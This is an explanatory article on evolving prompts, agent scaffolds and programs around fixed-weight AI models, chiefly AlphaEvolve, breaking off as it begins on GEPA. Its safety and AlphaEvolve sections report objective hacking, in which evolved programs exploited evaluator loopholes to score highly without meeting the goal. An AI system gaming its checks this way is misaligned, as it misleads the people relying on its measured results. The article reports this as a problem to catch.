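# Evolutionary selection of prompts, agent scaffolds and programs around AI models with fixed weights

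## What can evolve when a model's weights stay fixed

Evolutionary search around a fixed AI model is a family of methods for improving AI systems without retraining the model inside them. A program keeps a collection of texts, such as instructions to a model or computer code. It prompts a language model to write altered versions, scores each one with an automatic test, and starts the next round from those that did well. The model that writes the new versions ordinarily stays the same throughout. Well-known examples are AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs for mathematical and engineering problems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code.

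### Models, prompts and scaffolds

A foundation model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then use for many tasks. Its weights are a very long list of numbers that determine what output the model computes from a given input. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The training program measures the error in the model's output, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes two stages: pretraining, in which the model learns the regularities of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Once the developer stops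 training, the weights are fixed, or "frozen", and every later call applies the same weights to a new input.

Here, an artifact is anything outside the weights that someone can copy and edit. The simplest artifact is a prompt, the text that goes into the model, including any standing instructions. A larger one is a scaffold, the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Many engineers call this a "harness", and Osmani repeats their common formula in *Agent Harness Engineering*, "Agent = Model + Harness". Willison (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model that a harness extends with hidden prompts and callable tools. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of commands it may request. When the model's output names a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer.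 The weights retain nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to store and send back anything that should carry over. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) lists files used as lasting memory among the common design patterns, along with automated workflows and subordinate agents.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, which introduces a method for evolving prompts, give a compact notation for all this. A system Φ consists of language modules M, control flow C, and formats X and Y for its inputs and outputs:

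Φ = (M, C, X, Y), where each module Mᵢ = (πᵢ, θᵢ, Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the module's prompt, θᵢ the weights of the model behind it, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ the module's own formats. C is the logic that settles which module runs when, what passes between modules and when to call a tool. Write Π for all the prompts together and Θ for all the weights. The problem is then to find the Π and Θ that

maximise E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ] using at most B rollouts

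In this expression, x is a task, m is the information needed to grade it (such as a correct answer or tests for a piece of code), and μ is a metric that returns a number between 0 and 1. A rollout is one run of the system on a task, including the grading. Together, μ and m make up the evaluator, which automatically scores each candidate artifact. A good evaluator can be very simple. For example, one standard problem is to pack circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Finding a good packing is hard, but a few lines of code can add up the radii and check that no circles overlap.

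The notation makes it easy to see where methods differ.

| Method | What the search changes | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, e.g. GRPO | the weights Θ | prompts Π and control flow C |
| Prompt evolution, e.g. GEPA | the prompts Π | weights Θ and control flow C |
| Scaffold search, e.g. ADAS | control flow C, usually with the prompts Π | weights Θ |
| Program search, e.g. AlphaEvolve | a program that the model writes as its output | weights Θ |

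GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to a question and updates the model's weights to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. ADAS, short for Automated Design of Agentic Systems, has a model write new scaffolds as code. Program search differs from both because the program it evolves need not contain a model. For example, a finished circle-packing program runs on an ordinary computer.

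### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection, none of which mentions genes. The members of a population must vary. Their variation must be heritable, so that offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble the population at large. The variants must also differ in fitness, meaning that they leave "different numbers of offspring in immediate or remote generations" (*Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, 2018). Because these conditions are so abstract, they apply well beyond organisms. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to legal systems, car designs and AI agents.

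They also fit a loop in which a language model edits artifacts and a test scores them. The model serves as what evolutionary computing calls the variation operator, which makes new candidates from old ones. It computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and the software draws one at random, so the same request yields different edits on different calls. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that many AI models are single entities "intrinsically incapable of generating variation". That objection is fair if the model is the individual that evolves, but it doesn't rule out evolving prompts or programs, because one model can write thousands of different ones.

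Heredity is simpler here than in biology. The loop gives the model the parent's text, the model returns an edited copy, and any text it doesn't change is inherited exactly. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which agents played the Donor Game, where a player can give something up to benefit another. After each generation, the experimenters wrote the surviving agents' strategies into the new agents' prompts, so strategies passed between generations only as text.

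Differential fitness comes from the evaluator's scores. A candidate that scores well survives by entering the archive, the stored set of earlier candidates from which the loop draws new parents. In most designs, a candidate with a better score also reproduces more, because the loop chooses it as a parent more often.

Selecting from a single batch is useful even without heredity, as when a person asks a model for a hundred independent programs and keeps the best. Cumulative selection can be much stronger because it runs over many generations, each building on what survived the last. Suppose a good program needs ten separate improvements, and any one attempt has a 1% chance of finding a given improvement. The chance of finding all ten in one attempt is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰. If the loop can secure them one after another, each takes about 100 attempts on average, and the whole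 program takes about 1,000. This advantage depends on the score rising with every partial improvement, because the archive doesn't help if the score stays flat until all ten are in place.

*Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* reports a growing consensus that the three conditions suffice only for a limited kind of evolution, and that open-ended evolution, which continually produces novel organisms, needs something more. In the loops considered here, one obvious limit on novelty is the search space, the set of candidates that the problem's formulation allows. A person usually writes that formulation before the search begins.

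### Edits that are informed guesses

Biological mutations arise without regard to whether they would help the organism, but a language model can base its edits on an informed guess about what went wrong. In GEPA, the model receives the current prompt, a record of what happened when the system used it, the score, and written feedback such as a compiler's error messages, and is asked to write better instructions. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) credit a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin with foreseeing this kind of evolution, in which artificial organisms would pass on acquired characteristics directly and innovation would come from design rather than chance.

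Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to compare three versions of evolution. In the Darwinian version, each lineage's behaviour is fixed and only the lineages' shares of the population change. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In the agent-directed version, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them, keep the best, and choose how many to try. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution slowest. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, because selection can only spread behaviours that already exist.

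Informed edits create a difficulty for anyone who wants to credit the results to evolution. If each edit tends to be an improvement, scores will rise even when nothing is selected. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the two contributions. Let z be a parent's score, w its number of offspring, and d the average difference between its offspring's scores and its own. With w̄ for the mean number of offspring, the change in the population's mean score is

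Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·d)/w̄

The covariance term measures selection and is positive when higher-scoring parents leave more offspring. The other term measures transmission bias, a systematic change to a trait as it is copied. Suppose four prompts solve 40, 50, 60 and 70% of a set of tasks, for a mean of 55%. The loop discards the lower two and makes two edited copies of each of the others. Each copy scores 3 points higher than its parent, so the new mean is 68%. Selection contributed 10 of the 13 points gained, and the model's editing contributed 3. A model whose edits added 13 points to every prompt would have reached the same mean without selection, so rising scores alone cannot show that selection caused the improvement.

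The model that writes the edits also keeps the same weights throughout the search, so any blind spot in those weights recurs in every generation. In organisms, by contrast, genes build the machinery that copies and repairs DNA, so mutation rates can evolve. The model's edits may still get better, because the archive supplies better parents and more instructive failures as input. Models do change over years. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats gradient descent within one training run as development, comparable to the growth of an organism, and places evolution in the lineages of trained models that companies copy, modify and abandon. A search around one fixed model is too short to include that process.

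### Breeding and natural selection

So far "selection" has covered both artificial and natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish the two in a 2026 paper on AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment.

AlphaEvolve, GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine all use a form of selective breeding. Someone wrote a scoring rule, and a candidate reproduces only because the loop copies high scorers. A prompt that was good at getting itself copied by other means would gain nothing from it. Natural selection has no written scoring rule, and whatever gets copied persists, regardless of the reason. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* expects selection on agents in commercial use to fall between the two, because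 users and developers will favour the agents that do their tasks better, but no single evaluator defines "better".

Breeding and natural selection can go wrong in different ways. A breeder gets what the score rewards, so the danger is that the score doesn't match what the breeder intended. Under natural selection, a trait can spread even though nobody intended to reward anything.

### What a search costs

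The main reason to keep the weights fixed is cost. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) write that evaluating one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, depending on the model. They budgeted $20 for each program search in their mathematical tests. They estimate that an earlier scaffold search evaluated about 50 scaffolds for $300, or $6 each.

By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, cost $490 million to train. Epoch AI based this on about 246 million hours on H100 chips, at a rental price of around $2 an hour. The number of hours is based on vague public statements from xAI, so it could be far off. If the estimate is right, the same money would pay for between 49 million and 490 million scaffold evaluations, or 24.5 million program searches.

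Some frontier models are cheaper. According to a passage in Kaplan's article that backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took considerably less. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into money:

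cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

With their values for pretraining (a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, utilisation of 15 to 35%, and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour), 10²⁶ operations would cost about $120 million to $560 million. Even a tenth of the lower figure, $12 million, would cover 600,000 of the $20 searches. Developing a model also costs more than its final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of released models.

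Comparing the cost of a prompt search with the cost of training a frontier model makes the search look cheaper than it is, because the search needs a trained model that somebody has already paid for. For most people who want a better system, the alternative to a prompt search is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task. This costs far less than a full training run. Agrawal and colleagues say that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning typically needs tens of thousands of rollouts, which is a burden when each one involves expensive tools. They add that users often cannot fine-tune the largest or best models at all.

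Searches should become cheaper still. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a scaffold evaluation that costs $6 now would cost under 50 cents in a year at the same level of performance.

### What fixed weights do and do not bound

A single call to a fixed model can produce only what its weights can compute from the input. A better prompt may supply a missing fact or a clearer instruction, but the same weights process it. A program that makes many calls is not limited in this way, because it can save notes in a file and give them back to the model later, use a calculator for arithmetic, ask the model the same question repeatedly, or test an answer before accepting it.

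Repeating the same call and taking a majority vote can improve accuracy a little, but only on questions the model already tends to get right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. If the calls are independent, a majority vote over five of them is right about 68% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote lowers accuracy to about 32%.

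Checking the model's answers helps much more. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and a reliable test recognises the solution, then a program that makes 300 independent attempts will find a solution with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The weights still limit the chance of success on each attempt. If that chance is effectively zero, no practical number of attempts will help unless the problem can be split into smaller steps that the test can score separately.

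Measured ability depends on how much computation the surrounding program may use. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how long 289 software and cybersecurity tasks take people with the fewest tokens (fragments of text) that any observed agent had needed to solve them. Longer tasks needed more tokens, so a test with a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate the model's ability.

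*SIA*, a paper on systems that update both scaffold and weights, observes, however, that when the weights are fixed, automated scaffold edits mostly change parsing, retries and the dispatch of tool calls, and rarely add reasoning specific to the subject. The paper argues for training the weights as well, so this observation deserves some caution, but it is plausible. If a scaffold discards correct answers because they are in the wrong format, fixing it can raise the score sharply by recovering ability the model already had, without adding any reasoning.

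### Genetic programming and Promptbreeder

The idea of evolving programs is much older than language models. In genetic programming, which John Koza developed and popularised in the early 1990s, a program is a tree of operations. The computer makes new programs by swapping branches between two parents or replacing a branch at random, then runs each one to measure its fitness. Most random changes make a program worse or break it, so the method needs large populations and many generations. Using a language model to make the changes considerably reduces this need, because most of its edits are at least sensible code.

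Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied the idea to prompts. It kept a population of task prompts and repeatedly compared two of them on a sample of questions, replacing the loser with an altered copy of the winner. A language model made the alterations by following a "mutation prompt" that told it how to change the text. The mutation prompts also evolved, so selection acted on part of the process that produced the edits, though not on the model's weights. This qualifies the earlier statement that the source of the edits is static.

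### Capability and safety

The capability question is whether selection among artifacts lets a system do things that the same model could not do on the same budget without it. A useful test compares the system with a simpler procedure that has the same model, evaluator and budget but no lineage, meaning that it does not build new artifacts from previously selected ones. A comparison with the unimproved system is not enough, because informed edits, extra attempts and a good evaluator would raise the score even without a lineage.

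A system's behaviour, and therefore its safety, depends on its prompts and control flow as well as its weights. A developer may test a model carefully and never alter it, while the prompts and code around it go through hundreds of rounds of editing. It is then unclear whether the original test results still apply to the resulting system. Selection also favours whatever raises the score, including objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

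Lo and Zhao's model puts a figure on the second problem. In it, an action succeeds with probability p in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest when a fraction p of its members choose that action. If the fraction is f instead, the growth lost per generation is

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the right fraction is 0.7 but the evaluator rewards 0.5. A lineage that exactly meets the evaluator's target loses about 0.082 in log growth each generation, or 8% of its potential size. Trying more variants per generation brings the lineage to 0.5 sooner but doesn't reduce that loss.

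## AlphaEvolve: evolving programs that solve mathematical and engineering problems

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to edit programs, in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, compares it with the earlier FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. FunSearch needed millions of samples from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. It can also spend hours scoring a candidate program across many machines, while FunSearch had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

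Both systems evolve a program that produces a mathematical object, rather than the object itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can help. Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible but no triangles or loops of four. An ordinary search starts from a random network and adds or removes one line at a time, and it often gets stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves. The best network is highly regular, and a short program can describe it. Searching among short programs therefore favours regular objects.

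### How a run works

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, lists three things a person supplies to start a run: a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluation function. The initial program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The evaluation function may return several scores, and AlphaEvolve cannot edit it.

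The software then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent from the program database, together with a few other earlier programs that may serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the problem statement, and any equations, code or papers that the user has added. It can vary some of the wording at random so that the edits vary more.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits. Each one quotes a segment of the parent's code exactly and gives the code that should replace it. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied edits in large numbers and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
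4. The software applies the edits and runs the new program through the evaluator. The user can order the tests from easy to hard, so that a bad program fails early and cheaply.
5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores and output.

A child inherits its parent's unchanged code and can also pick up ideas from the other programs in the prompt, which makes the process a little like sexual reproduction. The prompts can evolve too. A model may propose instructions for later prompts, and AlphaEvolve keeps these in a separate database, much as Promptbreeder kept its mutation prompts.

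The program database is the archive, and it must keep one early success from crowding out other programs. Novikov and colleagues drew on two older methods to do this. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly on their own, so a successful lineage cannot quickly take over. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into the cells of a grid by features other than score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to cryptography, gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. Suppose a short program scores 90 and a long one scores 85. A plain ranking might discard the long program, but the grid keeps it if it is the best of the long ones, and its descendants may later overtake the short one. Novikov and colleagues say only that the database combines ideas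 from both methods, so the exact rule for choosing parents and the resulting strength of selection are not public.

For most of the mathematical problems, the evolving program searches for the answer instead of building it directly, which Georgiev and colleagues call "search mode". Each candidate program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and starts from the best object any earlier program has found. It is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus start a search through millions of objects on ordinary processors. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to win early in a run, while those that fine-tune an already good object tend to win later.

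Search mode passes on both the code and the best object found so far. A late program may look excellent mainly because it started from an excellent object, and might do badly from scratch. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether the programs themselves have improved, though not to a mathematician who only wants the object.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. His method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks and use the method at both levels. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the school method. For 56 years nobody found a method for real or complex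 numbers that needed fewer than 49 and could also be applied recursively.

Every such method has the same form. It computes R products, each of a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix A and a weighted sum of entries of the second matrix B, and then adds up multiples of these products to get the entries of the answer C:

mᵣ = (Σ uᵣ,ᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ) × (Σ vᵣ,ᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ) for r = 1, …, R

cᵢⱼ = Σᵣ wᵣ,ᵢⱼ mᵣ

The task is to find numbers u, v and w that give the right answer for every A and B, with R as small as possible. AlphaEvolve evolved a seed program that used standard gradient descent, adjusting u, v and w in small steps to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the lowest R at which it succeeded and how often it did so. It also rounded u, v and w to the nearest whole or half number before checking them, so every success was an exact method.

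The program that reached R = 48 took 15 mutations to produce. Among other changes, the mutations replaced the optimiser, added random noise that faded as the search went on, and penalised values far from an integer or half-integer. These are all standard ideas in machine learning, and the hard part was finding a combination that worked.

Novikov and colleagues tried 54 matrix sizes in all. AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications for 38, improved it for 14 and fell short for 2. Some examples:

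| Matrices multiplied | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |
| 4×4 by 4×9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6×6 by 6×6 | 153 | 156 |

Kauers and Wood independently reached 90 multiplications for the 4×5 by 5×6 case at about the same time. On sizes beyond 5×5, the evolved programs often ran out of memory.

The 48-multiplication method used complex numbers. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a symmetry of the problem that turns the complex solution into one with only rational coefficients. They did the same for the 3×4 by 4×7 case. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. Applied recursively to n×n matrices,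 it needs about 7.375 n^2.792 operations, compared with about 6 n^2.807 for Shmuel Winograd's variant of Strassen's method. By this count, the new version needs fewer operations only when n exceeds about a million, so in this form it is a mathematical advance with little practical use.

A related problem is to find how quickly the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. For n×n matrices, it grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians try to prove that the exponent ω is small. The school method gives an exponent of 3, and Strassen's gives about 2.81. For 40 years, every improvement has come from one family of techniques, whose latest form requires solving a very large optimisation problem. Any valid solution proves an upper bound on ω.

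Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (August 2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They reformulated the problem by hand to run on graphics processors, which let them raise the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. Their own optimiser then produced about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve produced the rest by improving that optimiser. They verified the new bound in exact arithmetic.

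Even this 40% may overstate what evolving the code achieved. Each evaluation took about five hours, and each new program started from the best solution its parent had found, so a long lineage had far more optimisation time than a single run. Dupont and colleagues don't report how well their hand-made optimiser would have done with the same total time. They expect further gains from this approach to be modest and think larger ones will need new mathematical ideas.

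### Other mathematical records

The white paper covers more than 50 other problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%. Most of the gains the white paper highlights are small. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians knew how to make 592 equal spheres touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve found a way to fit 593. In one circle-packing problem, it raised the sum of the radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358. In a Paul Erdős problem on overlapping sets, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

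Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then extended the test to 67 problems and published the failures along with the successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. They conceded that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. But preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took only up to a few hours on average, so four people could try dozens of problems in fields where they might otherwise have tried a few. In 2025 they judged that AlphaEvolve was good at finding results that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had found because searching for the right combination of standard ideas took too long. They did not recommend it for problems that need deep new insights.

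Some of their most interesting results came from "generalizer mode", a harder setting in which one program has to solve a problem at every size. One example is the search for the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The evaluator tested each program on many grid sizes, and AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions. Deep Think, a Gemini-based reasoning system, derived a formula for the construction's size and a proof, and AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, turned the proof into one that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

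In a related problem on Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction. The mathematicians used it as a starting point, simplified it by hand, and got a result that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one component of a system to measure how much worse the rest performs. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on matrix multiplication and on the problem of touching spheres. They averaged scores over three runs and plotted them against the share of the computing budget used.

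| Version | What changed | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | the model always edits the initial program | both |
| No context | the prompt contains no background on the problem | both |
| Small model only | one small model replaces the mixture of models | matrices |
| No prompt evolution | the instructions to the model do not evolve | matrices |
| No full-file evolution | only one part of the program, the loss function, can change | matrices |

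The AlphaEvolve paper reports that each component significantly improved the results. It shows this only as curves of an aggregated score and does not state the size of each improvement, so it is hard to say which component mattered most.

The version without evolution always started from the seed program, so it could not build on earlier improvements. It did worse on both problems, which is good evidence that cumulative selection contributed. The 48-multiplication result also supports this because it took 15 mutations, and a model that always started from the seed would have had to make all the necessary changes in one reply.

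The comparison doesn't show that the islands, the grid or the large population were necessary. A much simpler program could also carry out cumulative selection by keeping only the best version so far and editing it repeatedly. Novikov and colleagues did not include such a program in the comparison, and Gideoni and colleagues have since found simple searches competitive with code evolution.

Removing context or using a smaller model lowers the quality of the edits, which mainly reduces the transmission term in Price's equation. Performance fell in these cases too, so the results depend on informed edits as well as on selection.

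Georgiev and colleagues compared 50 runs using a cheap model with 20 using an expensive one on a problem about how strongly a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but it cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. If the calls were similarly long, the cheap runs cost roughly 7 to 15 times less in model fees, and beating the published record took only a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

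They also found that a run using only expensive models sometimes did worse than one that included cheap models. They suggest that a weaker model proposes worse edits on average but adds variety. This makes sense under selection, because bad edits do little harm once the evaluator discards them, while one unusual good edit can start a new lineage.

### The human work of posing a problem

AlphaEvolve automates the search, but a person has to turn a question into something it can search. Bäuerle and colleagues describe an inner loop, in which AlphaEvolve may write tens of thousands of programs over several days, and an outer loop, in which a person looks at the results, notices what is wrong with the problem as posed, and starts another experiment. The team developed an interface with in-house experts over nine months, then gave it to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians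 created more than 2,300 experiments, or over 200 each on average, and several of them published papers on their findings.

The outer loop is also a kind of search, in which people vary the problem's formulation and keep the versions that work. A published record therefore depends partly on this slower selection by experts, which the white paper's ablations did not measure.

Bäuerle and colleagues say that in-house experts spent many months discovering how best to frame problems for AlphaEvolve. For the problem of touching spheres, they got better results by asking for a time-limited search that improved both the positions of the spheres and the search method. The more obvious request, for a program that lists the positions, worked less well. The few hours of preparation that Georgiev and colleagues report drew on experience that the team had already built up. An assistant in the new interface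 passes on some of that experience by helping users write the problem statement, seed program and evaluator.

Using AlphaEvolve well depends largely on choosing a good score. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. The search was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the more natural count of touching pairs. The count increases only when two cylinders meet, so it doesn't reward moving them closer together.

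Expert hints also had a large effect. In one problem, the goal was to find small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points, where q is a square, which meant leaving out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how, and it soon found such sets. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

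People also have to watch for objective hacking. In Bäuerle and colleagues' study, some programs returned an unexpected type of data that caused the evaluator to wrongly give them high scores. Georgiev and colleagues found a subtler case. A condition such as "this function is never negative" covers infinitely many points, but an evaluator may check only finitely many, so a program can raise its score by breaking the condition between them. The interface now includes a short test run and an automated critic that checks for known loopholes before a costly experiment starts. These checks can catch familiar tricks, but a search that tries tens of thousands of programs may well find new ones.

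### Data centres and chips

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure, where small percentages are worth a lot. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each incoming job. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processing capacity is free, and that capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve started from the rule already in use and evolved a new one. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and m the fraction of its free memory. The new rule gives the machine the score

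−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to other objectives. The last two terms favour machines on which the job would use similar fractions of both resources. A machine with c = m = 0.2 scores −2.4, for example, while one with c = 0.1 and m = 0.4 scores −4.75.

Google evolved the rule in a simulator using past workloads, tested it on more recent ones and then deployed it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that, measured after deployment, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the gain persisted on real machines, which the evaluator had only simulated. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already judged suitable, so it cannot place a job on an unsuitable one. Google preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning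 partly because engineers could read the rule.

In its first chip result, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. Other design software would have caught the same redundancy later in the process.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year. The review also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a task that had previously taken people months, and that a change to Google's Spanner database cut the extra data written to storage by 20%. These are the developer's own figures, and the review gives few details of how Google measured them. By then, AlphaEvolve was also available to businesses through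 Google Cloud, and the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

### The path back to the weights

AlphaEvolve's models are fixed during a run, but the code it produces can help train later models. Much of training consists of matrix multiplications, which chips handle by cutting the matrices into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Google used AlphaEvolve to evolve a rule for choosing tile sizes in one important kernel, a low-level program that runs on the chip, and tested the rule on matrix shapes the search had not used. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the original announcement, reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

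These figures suggest that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%, so repeating the search on this kernel could not produce runaway gains. A 1% saving is still valuable on a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, and 1% of that is $4.9 million, enough for 245,000 program searches at $20 each.

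The saved engineering time may matter more, because it could let engineers try more ideas in a year. Evolution cut the work of tuning the kernel from several months to days according to the white paper, or from weeks to days according to the announcement.

The new rule speeds up training by changing how the chip divides up a multiplication. The operation itself is unchanged, so a model trained with the rule should learn much the same things. Google gets a better model only if it spends the saved time or money on something useful, such as more training. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next model to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help, which would let discoveries made by selection among programs shape the weights more directly. They call this a natural next step but report no results. Other researchers have built systems that train the weights as part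 of the search.

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains from this feedback moderate and said each round of it takes months. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), still finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. According to figures from the report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

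A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. In a *Financial Times* interview summarised by Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between October 13 and November 18.

The difference is partly one of definition, because these accounts count any case in which AI helps researchers design, train or debug its successors as recursive self-improvement. Such help could make a model much better without measurably speeding up the whole research process. Kavukcuoglu's claim about release speed is harder to reconcile with the October finding, although a company can release several versions in quick succession without doing the underlying research faster. The safety report is probably better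 evidence, because it assesses the whole research process, while the interview gives one executive's judgement. Google had an interest in both messages, since a finding of rapid acceleration would raise safety concerns and a story of rapid progress helps to sell models. Neither statement isolates the effect of evolved code, which is likely to be much smaller than that of ordinary AI help with programming.

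## GEPA: evolving prompts instead of training weights

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, changes only a system's prompts, searching for instructions that will help a model with tasks that weren't used in the search. AlphaEvolve's winning program doesn't have to work anywhere else, because it only has to solve one hard problem. Agrawal and colleagues offer GEPA as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs fewer trial runs, and they argue that a model can learn more from reading about its failures than from a long series of scores.

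### One round of the search

GEPA splits the available tasks into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a selection set, which it uses only to compare candidates. The pool begins with a single candidate, the system with its original prompts. Each round then goes as follows:

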